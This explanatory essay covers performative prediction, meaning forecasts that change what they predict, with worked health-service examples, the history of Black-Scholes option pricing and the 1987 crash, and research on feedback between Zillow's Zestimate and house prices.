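# How acting on a model's predictions changes what the model describes

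## A model's target before and after someone acts on it

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted to past data, that uses information about a case to estimate something unknown, called its target, such as next month's share price, a patient's chance of dying, or the number of burglaries in a district next week. Forecasting an eclipse has no effect on the moon, but forecasts about people usually go to someone who will act on them, and those actions can change the target. Drivers who hear that a road is clear take it and make it congested. When a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a film, the site puts the film at the top of the page, where the visitor is more likely to click on it. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the problem in machine learning. Economists have argued about it since the 1920s.

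Once people act on a model's output, "the target" can mean two quantities. The pre-action target is the target as it is, or would be, if nobody acted on the output. The post-action target is the target after people have acted. A model can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Suppose 40% of a group will fall ill within a year if nobody intervenes. A health service has a prevention programme that cuts the risk to 20%, and it runs the programme whenever the forecast for the group is above 30%. A rule like this for turning predictions into actions is called a policy.

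Suppose the forecast is 40%. The service runs the programme, 20% of the group fall ill, and the forecast is 20 points too high compared with the year's records. Yet it described the pre-action target exactly, and because it prompted the programme, half of the people who would have fallen ill stayed well. This is a self-defeating prediction, one that moves the target away from the predicted value. Now suppose the forecast is 20%. The service does nothing, 40% fall ill, and the forecast is 20 points too low. This forecast did not change the target. It was simply wrong about the group's risk, and would have been just as wrong if the forecaster had never shared it.

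### Why no forecast can come true under the threshold

Even a cleverer forecaster could not find a forecast that comes true here. Suppose R(f) is the share of the group who fall ill when the forecast is f. R is called the response function, and it gives the outcome that follows each possible prediction. In this example, R(f) is 40% for every forecast up to and including 30%, and 20% for every forecast above that. A forecast comes true if R(f) = f, but R(f) is higher than every forecast in the first range and lower than every forecast in the second.

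No forecast matches the outcome it produces, because the outcome jumps at the threshold. A forecast of exactly 30% leads to an outcome of 40%, and a forecast just above 30% leads to an outcome of about 20%. The outcome skips the values in between, where a match would have to be.

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought economic forecasters faced much the same problem. According to van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science*, he argued that firms read a published forecast of the business cycle and raise or cut their production in response, which makes the forecast false. Firms adapt to a corrected forecast too, so the series of false forecasts may never end. The health service's forecaster would likewise predict 40% in the first year, 20% in the second after seeing the first year's records, then 40% again. Morgenstern also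 used the example of Sherlock Holmes escaping from Moriarty by train. Holmes should get off early if Moriarty expects him to ride through to Dover, but stay on if Moriarty expects him to get off early. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

### A gradual response, and a forecast that confirms itself

A forecast can come true if the service responds gradually. For example, it could treat nobody at a forecast of 20% or less, everybody at 40% or more, and a share that rises evenly in between, so that a forecast of 25% brings a quarter of the group into the programme. Each extra point on the forecast then brings in another 5% of the group, which lowers the overall rate of illness by one point. Between 20% and 40%, R(f) = 60% − f. A forecast of 40% still produces 20% illness, and a forecast of 20% still produces 40%. But at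 a forecast of 30%, the service treats half of the group. The treated half has a risk of 20% and the other half a risk of 40%, so the rate for the whole group is 30%, which matches the forecast.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, working separately, showed that a self-confirming prediction exists whenever the response function R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and the outcome stays within fixed bounds. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. For a single quantity the proof is short. If forecast and outcome both range from 0 to 100%, the outcome minus the forecast is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 100%. Because R has no jumps, this difference must equal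 zero at some forecast in that range. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology about continuous maps of a region into itself.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for some forecast to come true. The service might be short of beds and withdraw care from any group with a forecast above 30%, and losing care might raise the group's risk from 40% to 60%. This response also jumps, yet a forecast of 60% comes true. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it brings the target closer to the predicted value. The textbook case is a bank run, in which customers hear that a bank will fail and take out their money, which makes the bank fail. Self-fulfilling predictions can look misleadingly accurate afterwards. The 60% forecast would match the records perfectly, although it was 20 points above the group's risk before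 the service acted on it.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no influence on events, from a public one. In the example with the gradual policy, the correct private prediction is 40% and the correct public prediction is 30%. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, they concluded that the serious difficulties of social forecasting are those of private prediction, and that publishing a prediction does not by itself make a correct one impossible. Their theorem answers Morgenstern's claim that every published forecast must fail, but it does not tell a forecaster which number to publish. Palacio-Vera objects that choosing the number requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the service's clinics heed the forecast, the programme reaches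 half as many people at every forecast, the outcome becomes 50% − f/2, and the self-confirming forecast moves from 30% to 33⅓%. A forecaster who expected every clinic to heed it would publish 30% and see 35%.

Trial and error need not find the number either. Under the original gradual policy a forecast of 35% produces 25% illness, a corrected forecast of 25% produces 35%, and the corrections swing to and fro around 30% for ever. (Whether repeated correction settles down depends on how strongly the outcome responds, which is the central question in the theory of retraining.)

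*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a forecaster who wants to minimise squared error and whose forecast guides a decision-maker. If the forecaster knows exactly how the decision-maker will react, the best forecast fully corrects for the reaction and is unbiased. If the reaction is uncertain, the forecaster faces a trade-off between bias and variance. In the health example, suppose the programme cuts the risk by either 10 or 30 points, with equal chances, instead of by 20 for certain. The more people the service treats, the less predictable the year's illness becomes. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is now about 29.4%, at which the service treats slightly less than half of the group and the expected outcome is about 30.6%. The forecaster knowingly publishes a number that is a little too low because a lower forecast leads the service to treat fewer people, which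 makes the outcome less variable.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the question to a model of general exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Leaving aside the programme's cost, a forecast that comes true can be worse for people's health than one that doesn't. At the self-confirming forecast of 30%, 30 people in every hundred fall ill, compared with 20 at the self-defeating forecast of 40%. A service that paid its forecaster for accuracy against the year's records would therefore reward the forecast that leads to ten more cases of illness per hundred people.

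### Four things an action can change

So far the programme has changed the target itself, because fewer people fall ill. An action can also change how the target is recorded, whether or not the target changes. Suppose that doctors ordinarily notice half of all cases, but the programme's check-ups catch every case. Without the programme, 40 people in a hundred fall ill and 20 of them are recorded. With it, 20 fall ill and all 20 are recorded, so the recorded rate stays the same even though the illness rate has halved. If the check-ups found every case but prevented none, the recorded rate would double from 20 to 40 with no change in how many people fell ill. Anyone who mistook the recorded rate for the illness rate would wrongly conclude that the first programme had no effect and that the second made people ill.

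An action can also change the link between the model's inputs and the outcome. Suppose the model predicts a 40% rate of illness for the group because its members have high blood pressure. Once the programme reaches all of them, people with high blood pressure have a 20% rate of illness in the new data. The association in the data has changed, even though untreated high blood pressure is as dangerous as before. Engineers use the term distribution shift when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the influence of predictions on their targets usually appears in machine learning under that name. Engineers routinely respond by retraining the model, which means fitting it again on data gathered after an earlier version was in use. Under the threshold policy, the retrained model would forecast 20%, the service would stop the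 programme, and the rate of illness would return to 40%.

People can also break the link between a model's inputs and its target by changing the inputs. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of governments that allocate benefits by predicted poverty. People adapt to the score, and the statistical regularities behind it collapse. A household that learns which answers on a form lead to a benefit may change its answers without becoming poorer.

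Finally, acting on a model's predictions can have consequences that the model has no variable for. The prevention programme may take nurses away from another clinic, cause side effects, or prompt an insurer to raise premiums for everyone enrolled. Comparing forecasts with rates of illness will not reveal these consequences, because the data do not record them. To find them, someone has to suspect them and collect other data.

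### Performativity, and what a forecast refers to

Performativity is the general name for the causal influence of a model or prediction on its own target. The word goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who applied it in the 1950s to utterances that do something instead of reporting it, such as "I do" at a wedding. In *The modes of performativity*, Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,741 publications that use the word, in fields from gender studies to geography, and its meaning varies across those fields.

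For models with a quantitative target, the most useful distinction comes from the sociology of finance. In *An engine, not a camera*, MacKenzie (2006) first distinguished cases where people in an economy use some piece of economics from cases where that use has some effect on economic processes. He then divided the second category by the direction of the effect. In "Barnesian" performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, practical use of a model makes the world more like the model's picture of it. The usual example is an option-pricing formula that traders used and prices came to match. In counterperformativity, use makes the world less like the picture. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, argue that this is more than ordinary failure. Markets rarely match any model exactly, but in a counterperformative case the use of the model itself creates the discrepancy.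 In the health example, the 20% forecast is an ordinary failure and the 40% forecast is counterperformative, although both have an error of 20 points.

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objected to borrowing the word from Austin. Saying "I promise" constitutes the promise rather than causing it, whereas a pricing formula affects prices only through a long causal chain in which people learn it, believe it, and trade on it. Strictly speaking, Mäki argued, it is people who shape the economy, not theories. The response function for any forecast likewise depends on what people do with the forecast. The 40% forecast prevents illness only under a policy of treating high-risk groups. Under a policy of withdrawing care, the same forecast would make more people ill.

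In *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, Ortmann (2026) replies to Mäki that Austin eventually abandoned the sharp line between describing and doing, so the wider use of "performativity" is legitimate as long as its users specify which effects they mean. Ortmann classifies performativity by what the effects fall on. A claim or model is generically performative if issuing it has any effect on the world. It is reflexively performative if it affects the thing it refers to in a way that bears on whether the claim or model is true or accurate. The most extreme cases are constitutive, such as "I resign", where the utterance creates the fact it refers to. Machine-learning researchers' definition of performativity corresponds to the reflexive kind.

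Users of the classification must say what a forecast refers to, which Ortmann counts as a merit. A doctor who tells a patient how exercise affects life expectancy may well change what the patient does, but the advice stays true whether or not the patient takes it, so the effect is generic. The health service's 40% forecast can be read in two ways. If it means that 40% will fall ill unless somebody acts, it stays true after the programme. If it means simply that 40% will fall ill, the programme makes it false, and the effect is reflexive. The number, the programme and the year are the same in both readings, so someone who sees only "40%" on a screen cannot tell whether the records can refute it.

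### Outcomes with and without the action

Statisticians have a notation that removes the ambiguity. Let Y be 1 if a person falls ill and 0 if not. Y(0) is that person's outcome without the programme, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. In the example, Y(0) averages 0.40 over the group and Y(1) averages 0.20. If the service treats a share s of the group, chosen at random, the expected rate of illness is (1 − s) × 0.40 + s × 0.20. The response function is this expression with s set by the forecast.

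A counterfactual prediction is a prediction of what would happen under a stated action, including no action. One example is "The average of Y(0) is 0.40". The programme cannot make this prediction false, but it can make it impossible to check. Each person has only one recorded outcome, Y(1) if the service treats them and Y(0) if it does not, so a service that treats everybody has no observations of Y(0). The gradual policy avoids this problem when it treats half of the group by lot. The untreated half then shows a rate of about 40% and the treated half about 20%, and the difference estimates the programme's effect.

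Two standard measures of a model's quality depend on which of these outcomes the evaluator has. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who falls ill had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the people given a forecast of 20% should fall ill. If a model gives a forecast of 40% to each of a hundred people and 10% to each of another hundred, and 40 and 10 of them fall ill without any programme, its calibration is perfect and its AUC is 0.70. Doubling both forecasts would not change the ranking or the AUC, but the forecasts would then be twice the observed frequencies.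 If the service instead treats the first hundred and 20 of them fall ill, an evaluator who has only the records will report that the model overstates high risks by a factor of two, even though its forecasts of Y(0) were exactly right.

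## Option pricing: a formula that traders used and prices came to match

An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to trade an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a certain date. A call option is a right to buy, and a put option is a right to sell. Someone who pays $4 for a call on a share with a strike price of $100 makes $16 if the share is worth $120 when the option expires, and loses the $4 if it is worth $95.

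Brokers had sold options for centuries on the fringes of the stock market without an agreed way to value them. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for doing so, and their colleague Robert C. Merton derived it more rigorously. Within a few years, option prices in Chicago were close to the formula's values. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argued that prices came to fit the formula partly because traders used it, and that the formula had not uncovered an existing pattern.

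### What the formula takes in and gives out

For a share that pays no dividend, the price of a call is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the current share price, K the strike price, T the time in years until the option expires, and r the riskless interest rate, roughly what a safe government pays on its debt. The last input, σ, is the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price fluctuates. A volatility of 20% means that the share's annual return falls within 20 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three. N(x) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

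A three-month call with a strike price of $100, on a share trading at $100, is worth $4.49 when the interest rate is 4% and volatility is 20% (d₁ is 0.15 and d₂ is 0.05). At a volatility of 30%, it is worth $6.46. Traders can look up the other inputs, but they have to estimate volatility, because the option's value depends on how much the share will fluctuate before the option expires.

Earlier formulas required investors' expectations and attitudes to risk as inputs, which nobody could measure. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how the economist Case Sprenkle tried to work them out from market prices and found it impossible. Black and Scholes removed these inputs by using a hedge, a second position that cancels the risk of the first. In the example, a $1 rise in the share adds about 56 cents to the value of the call, so a trader who has sold one call and owns 0.56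 of a share neither gains nor loses from a small move in either direction. A position without risk should earn only the riskless rate, and that condition fixes the price of the call whether or not investors expect the share to rise.

The 0.56 changes as the share price moves, so the trader has to keep buying and selling shares to stay hedged. Merton showed that if the trader could do this continuously, all the risk would disappear, and a changing mixture of shares and borrowed cash would copy the option's returns exactly. The formula's price is the cost of making that copy.

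The result depends on strong assumptions. Volatility is constant, and share prices follow a "lognormal random walk", in which each change is independent of the last and very large moves are extremely rare. Trading costs nothing, anyone can borrow any amount at the riskless rate, and short selling (selling borrowed shares) carries no penalty. MacKenzie calls the assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973, when commissions were high, the Federal Reserve restricted borrowing to buy shares, and people who lent shares to short sellers kept the sale proceeds as collateral.

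### Price sheets in Chicago

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first exchange to trade only options, opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had paid Scholes and Merton to have the formula's values ready for that day. Calls were trading 30–40% above those values. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, Gladstein rang Scholes to complain that the model was "a joke". Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it, and Gladstein asked the bank for more money so that he could sell overpriced options.

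In the example, a price 35% above the formula's would be about $6.06, which is what the formula gives if the volatility is 28% instead of 20%. An option's implied volatility is the volatility found by running the formula backwards from its market price. It let traders compare dozens of options with different strike prices and expiry dates on a single scale, and they soon talked of buying and selling volatility.

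Black and Scholes tested the formula on the records of a New York options broker and found an approximate fit, though sellers generally got favourable prices. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices in Chicago were further from the formula than New York's had been. By the second half of the 1970s, MacKenzie writes, the discrepancies in Chicago had shrunk "to the point of economic insignificance". The formula also requires options on the same share to have the same implied volatility whatever their strike price, and the financial economist Mark Rubinstein found that they broadly did. Prices continued to match the formula roughly until 1987.

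Black had meanwhile been selling subscribers printed sheets of the formula's theoretical prices. Traders carried the sheets with them, and some simply quoted prices from them. The instructions also taught subscribers to "spread", which meant finding two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buying the one with the lower figure and selling the other. Suppose a call with a strike price of $100 has an implied volatility of 20%, and one with a strike price of $110 has 30%. Buying the first raises its price and selling the second lowers its price, so the two implied volatilities converge. Rubinstein was testing whether these volatilities were equal, and MacKenzie and Bamford suggest that spreading helped the formula pass.

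However, spreading could not set the overall level of prices. If every option on a share had an implied volatility of 30% while the share's actual volatility was 20%, all the options would be too expensive, but a spreader would find nothing to trade. The formula's fit therefore had two parts, the overall level of prices and the equality of implied volatilities across strike prices, and these may have had different causes.

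### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

In 1976 another financial economist, Hayne Leland, saw a use for the theory outside the options market. An investor who owns shares can limit possible losses by buying puts, but puts are expensive. Leland reasoned from the theory that the investor could instead copy a put by moving money between shares and cash. He helped found a firm that sold this service as portfolio insurance, and many large institutions bought it as share prices boomed in the 1980s.

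Suppose a fund has $100 to invest in the share from the earlier example and wants three months' protection against a price below $100. Under the theory, ignoring the cost of the protection, it should hold 0.56 of a share and keep the rest in cash. If the price drops to $90 straight away, the right holding becomes 0.18 of a share, so the fund has to sell about two-thirds of its holding. One small fund's sales would hardly affect the market, but if many large funds follow the same rule, their sales push the price down further and they all have to sell again. Traders call this a gamma trap, after the Greek letter for the rate at which the required hedge changes with the share price. The formula leaves this out because Black, Scholes and Merton assumed that hedging does not affect how share prices move.

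On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 20%. Portfolio insurers did most of their selling in futures on the index, which are contracts whose value follows it, and these fell by 29%. That day the futures trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that if he made all the sales the method required, prices would "go to zero". Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that a 29% fall in the futures had a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ under the random walk assumed in the formula.

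People still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash, and MacKenzie and Bamford concede that it is hard to be certain even in retrospect. Heavy selling by insurers would explain why futures fell further than the index, but other frightened investors could sell futures too. Many people had expected share prices to drop before long, though not so fast. Share prices also fell steeply that month in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, which is evidence against it being the main cause. If the insurers' sales did deepen the fall, they are a case of what MacKenzie calls counterperformativity, because a practice based on the formula helped produce a price movement that the formula's assumptions make almost impossible.

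### The pattern that replaced the flat line

Volatility in the formula is a property of the share, so it cannot depend on an option's strike price. A chart of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line. Derman and Kani (1994) report in *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* that since the crash, options on a share index with low strike prices have had higher implied volatilities than those with high ones. Their example is S&P 500 options with 47 days to run on 31 January 1994. Puts with strike prices below the index, which pay out only if it falls a long way, had higher implied volatilities than calls with strike prices above it. Traders call this slope a skew, or a smile where the line curves up at both ends.

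The difference in price can be large. A three-month put with a strike price of $90 on the $100 share is worth 58 cents at a volatility of 20%, and $1.79 at 30%. If options with strike prices near $100 have an implied volatility of 20% and this put has 30%, its buyer pays about three times what the formula gives at 20%. One likely reason is that big falls are much more common than the random walk predicts, so protection against them is worth more.

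Rubinstein, whose tests had once supported the formula, wrote in *Implied Binomial Trees* that it had become steadily less reliable in the markets where it should have worked best. He proposed working backwards from observed option prices to the probabilities they imply for different future levels of the index.

### Did using the formula cause the fit?

The pre-action target here is what option prices in Chicago would have been after 1973 if no trader had had the formula, and nobody can observe it. Perhaps the formula was right, and prices would have reached its values anyway once the market was working properly. Some support for this comes from the mathematician Edward Thorp, who in 1967 began using a nearly identical formula, reached partly by guesswork, to find grossly overpriced options to sell. MacKenzie notes that options were generally a poor purchase before 1973, because buyers could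 too seldom exercise them at a profit. The formula described prices poorly at that time, but it was already useful for identifying options that cost more than they were worth.

MacKenzie does not deny this. *The Scottish Verdict*, Healy's (2006) review of MacKenzie's book, quotes him rejecting the "crude claim" that any formula could have become true if people with enough authority had proposed it. Traders who relied on a formula that valued the first call at $2 would be selling for $2 an option that costs about $4.49 to copy, and they would lose money until they stopped. The formula had to be roughly right about the cost of copying an option for traders to keep using it. But prices might not have moved as far, or as fast, if traders had not used it.

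The argument about options is part of a wider one about whether economics makes people and markets fit its theories. Lowe's *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (2018) examines the best-known general case that it does, made by Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton in 2005. They argued that theories can create the behaviour they predict by shaping institutions and people's ideas of what is normal. Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which people could contribute to a common fund. A strong version of economic theory predicts that nobody will contribute. Most groups gave 40–60% of their resources, but economics graduate students gave about 20%. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected that reality and human nature limit which theories can fulfil themselves, and that believing a false theory does not make it true. The experiments do not settle the dispute, because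 people who are already more self-interested may be more likely to study economics.

Felin and Foss are right that using a model is not enough to make it accurate. Investors adopted the capital asset pricing model, which relates a share's expected return to how closely it moves with the whole market, but Healy observes that their use of it has not improved its fit with the data. Traders also kept using the Black-Scholes-Merton formula after 1987, and the flat line did not return. In the 1970s, though, traders could profit when an option's price differed from the formula's, and those who did so narrowed the gap.

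Mäki objects to the word "performativity", but he expressly set aside the evidence, so his objection leaves open whether traders' use of the formula brought prices closer to it. He allows that a theory can both change a market and describe it truly. MacKenzie and Bamford accept his point that the formula's effects are causal, and call their own account of the causes tentative.

The opening of the exchange is a stronger rival explanation, at least for the level of prices. Before 1973, brokers sold one-off contracts to members of the public, who could not easily compare them. On the exchange, professionals competed to buy and sell standard contracts. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, compared option prices from the nineteenth century with modern ones. He found that the main change was a sharp drop in implied volatility relative to the actual volatility of shares, which appeared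 as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. Such a sudden drop suggests that competition caused much of the fall in prices. It cannot have caused all of it, because Gladstein found that calls were still 30–40% too expensive on the first day.

Trading costs and rules changed over the same years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. Technology and free-market politics account for much of that change, but the formula also contributed. Regulators had associated options with gambling, and the exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, credited the formula with ending that association. Regulators also let the exchange's market makers, the professionals who stand ready to buy and sell, hedge entirely with borrowed money if they kept their shareholdings close to the amount calculated from the theory. Regulators were therefore using the formula, which assumes unlimited borrowing, to decide who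 could borrow more.

The equality of implied volatilities across strike prices is the part of the fit most likely to have come from traders' use of the formula. Mixon found that the skew existed in the nineteenth century in much the same form as today. The equal volatilities of the 1970s and 1980s therefore look like an exception between two periods of skew, and they coincided with the years when Black's subscribers were trading such differences away. Lower commissions and more competition would not obviously have removed a skew, and if pricing options at equal volatilities had been correct all along, traders would have had little reason to stop after the 1987 crash. The comparison is imperfect because Rubinstein's early tests used options on individual shares, while the best-documented skew since the crash is in index options.

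## House valuations: an online estimate that buyers and sellers respond to

A trader who thinks an option is too expensive can sell it within seconds, and trades like that helped pull option prices towards the formula. Houses are harder to price and trade. No two are the same, years can pass between sales of the same house, and most owners have little experience of selling. A free estimate from a well-known website can therefore influence what owners ask and what buyers offer.

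The best-known online estimate is the Zestimate, from the American property website Zillow. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, the company publishes one for more than 110 million homes and updates it several times a week. The Zestimate predicts the price a home would fetch in an ordinary sale at full value, which excludes foreclosures and sales between relatives. A neural network computes it from tax records, earlier sales, market trends and features such as floor area and number of bedrooms. Once a home is on sale, the network also uses the asking price and the number of days on the market.

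TowneBank Mortgage's *How Accurate are Zestimates?* puts the median error in mid-2025 at 1.9% for homes on the market and about 7.0% for other homes. The asking price probably explains much of the difference, because it gives the model a valuation by someone who knows the house.

The pre-action target is the price a home would fetch if neither the buyer nor the seller had seen a Zestimate, and the post-action target is the price it fetches when they have. Zillow says the Zestimate does not influence asking prices and that its purpose is to "track the market, not drive it". If that were so, the two targets would be the same.

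### From one estimate to the next

Suppose the Zestimate for a house is too high. The owner looks it up and asks for more than they otherwise would. Zillow's model uses the asking price as an input, so the high price keeps the updated estimate high. A buyer sees that the two numbers roughly agree and pays a little more. The sale price is then used in the next estimate of that house and of similar houses nearby, whose owners may look up their own estimates before they sell.

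Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured the links in this loop. They collected the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample is the 38,491 homes that went on sale and met their criteria.

A good location raises both a home's Zestimate and its asking price, so a correlation between the two would not show that one causes the other. Fu and colleagues therefore used Zillow's algorithm updates of April, June and October 2019, which changed Zestimates for reasons unrelated to changes in the homes. For example, a new version might give more weight to garages. Estimates for homes with garages would then jump overnight, although buyers liked garages no more than before. If sellers of these homes then started asking for more, compared with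 sellers of homes without garages, the new estimates would be the likely cause. The method fails only if people changed how they valued the same features when Zillow updated the algorithm.

A 1% higher Zestimate before listing led owners to ask for 0.733% more. When Fu and colleagues used only homes listed within about a month of an update, where the comparison is most reliable, the increase was 0.579%. Both results contradict Zillow's statement about asking prices.

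The effect on buyers was smaller and less certain. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. This estimate comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose prices. Without the June update, the estimate drops to 0.054% and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the main analysis, the Zestimate had no clear effect on whether homes sold or how quickly.

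The 0.081% estimate holds the asking price fixed, so it leaves out any effect the Zestimate has on buyers through the asking price. In the same data, homes with a 1% higher asking price sold for 0.939% more. If the higher asking price caused all of that difference, a 1% higher Zestimate would add about 0.7% to the sale price through the asking price (0.733 × 0.939). The true figure is probably lower, since owners of better homes both ask for more and get more. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) also used Zillow's updates and estimated an average effect of 15%, meaning that a Zestimate $10,000 higher adds $1,500 to the expected sale price.

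The estimate responds quickly to the market. In Pittsburgh, the average Zestimate was about $223,000 just before listing, and the average asking price was $253,000. When data were next collected, about two weeks later, the average Zestimate had risen to $249,000. Malik and Manzoor also found that when a home sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more.

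### When a 10% error fades

Whether an error in the estimate lasts depends on how much of it passes into sale prices and then into the next estimate. Suppose a group of similar houses would each sell for $400,000 if nobody saw an estimate, but the website values them all at $440,000, which is 10% too high. Part of that error passes into the sale prices, and the website's next estimate is the average of those prices.

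| Share of the error that reaches sale prices | Sale price | Gap between estimate and sale price | Error in the next estimate | Error after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $406,000 | $34,000 | 1.5% | under 0.001% |
| 75% | $430,000 | $10,000 | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| 100% | $440,000 | none | 10% | 10% |

The error shrinks each round if the share is below 100%, though at 75% it takes eight rounds to fall to 1%. At 100% it never shrinks, because buyers pay the estimated price and the next estimate equals what they paid. The model may also base only part of its next estimate on sale prices. If half comes from sale prices and half from accurate outside information, a share of 75% leaves an error of 3.75% after one round.

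Averaging across comparable houses also reduces the error. If only one of 25 comparable houses had the wrong estimate, a share of 75% would leave an error of 0.3% in the next estimate for the group. Random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the errors most likely to last are those that shift estimates across a whole area in the same direction.

If each new version of the model adds an error of 2 percentage points, the total error builds up to 8 points when the share is 75%. At that level, the loop removes 2 points per round and the new version adds 2. When the share is 15%, the total settles at about 2.4 points.

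Fu and colleagues simulated a more detailed loop with 10,000 comparable homes. In week 21 they raised the Zestimates by 20% on average. Asking prices jumped, sale prices rose much less, and both were back to normal after about 60 weeks. When they instead raised one week's sale prices by 20%, the effect was gone after about 20 weeks. As in the example, the disturbances faded because each measured response was less than one-for-one and the algorithm averaged over many homes.

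The simulation probably understates the effect on sale prices. Its sale prices respond to the Zestimate by 0.081 but not to the asking price, so asking for more never itself raises what an owner gets. Adding a response to the asking price would strengthen the loop and could slow the fading, but the fading would continue as long as the combined response stayed below one-for-one, as it does even with the generous figure of 0.7.

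The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test in a real market. Some homes were already on sale when the United States declared a national emergency in March 2020, so their asking prices predated the shock. Fu and colleagues used the sale prices of these homes to sort postal districts into those where the shock had pushed prices unexpectedly up and those where it had pushed them down. Among later listings, asking prices in the "up" districts were about 4% higher than in the "down" districts in May and June, 5% higher in July and August, and 2% higher by the end of the year, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gap in sale prices peaked at about 5% in May and June and disappeared by the end of the year.

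This is good evidence against a spiral, in which the gap would have kept growing, but weaker evidence that the loop has no lasting effect. The gap in Zestimates before listing was still 4% in November and December. It was no longer statistically significant, but the margin of error included both zero and the original gap of about 6%. The test also has no comparison group of districts without Zestimates, so it cannot show whether prices would have recovered sooner if Zillow had published nothing.

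### A model in which the estimate looks too accurate

In the table, the gap between the estimate and the sale price shrinks as the estimate's influence grows, even though the estimate is $40,000 too high in every row. Zillow can compare its estimates only with sale prices, so if buyers and sellers rely on the Zestimate, it will look more accurate than it is. Malik and Manzoor developed a theory of the housing market based on this problem.

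In their model, people value a home by mixing their own judgement with the algorithm's price. If v is the home's value without the algorithm's influence, z is the algorithm's price and α is the weight that people give it, the expected sale price is

p = (1 − α)·v + α·z

The website can therefore observe only the gap p − z = (1 − α)(v − z). At α = 0.75, this is a quarter of the true gap, v − z, as in the table. Sale prices also vary at random, so the estimate looks too accurate only once α is large enough.

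The website then publishes its apparent accuracy, and people who see a smaller error rely on the algorithm more. That shrinks the apparent error again, which increases reliance further. Full reliance (α = 1) is always a possible end point, and it is the only one if the algorithm starts out accurate enough compared with people's own judgement. At full reliance, the estimates are self-fulfilling, because every home sells for exactly its estimate and the algorithm learns only from prices that its own earlier estimates set. Sale prices don't reflect changes in buyers' tastes, so they no longer track what people would otherwise have paid.

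Malik and Manzoor agree with Fu and colleagues that an error in one home's estimate gradually fades, and they say that their model produces no price bubbles. The two groups differ on how much people rely on the estimate. Fu and colleagues' simulation keeps people's responses at the strengths measured in 2019, all below one-for-one. Malik and Manzoor let reliance rise with the algorithm's reported confidence, and they assume that neither the public nor the website corrects for the loop. The first version of Fu, Jin and Liu's paper suggested nearly the opposite, that shocks died out because Zillow had built in guard rails and because people adjusted their confidence in the Zestimate to what they saw in the market. One likely guard rail is that Zillow more often hides a Zestimate that is far from the asking price.

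The fact that a shock fades within a year doesn't rule out a slow rise in reliance over many years. The measured level of reliance is more informative. Zillow was founded in 2006, yet Malik and Manzoor's estimate is 15%, far below 100%. Either the market is moving towards full reliance very slowly or something is limiting how far reliance rises.

Zillow itself may help limit the feedback between its estimates and sale prices. It publishes a range of likely prices alongside each Zestimate, and an update in June 2021 widened the average range from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's value even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Malik and Manzoor read this as a sign that the earlier ranges had been too narrow, which would fit their theory. But their model assumes that a website does not correct its own overconfidence, as Zillow may have done here.

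A third model predicts steady house-price inflation. In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024), Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues objected that Fu and colleagues let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a house is worth $400,000. If the estimate is $420,000, the owner holds out for that price and gets it, and the neighbours raise their own expectations. If the estimate is $380,000, buyers who visit the house still pay $400,000, and the algorithm treats the $20,000 difference as a rise in local prices. Both errors push prices up. This result depends on a permanent seller's market, in which no house sells for less than its estimate. If buyers can refuse to pay an inflated estimate, some houses sell for less than their estimates, and errors can cancel again.

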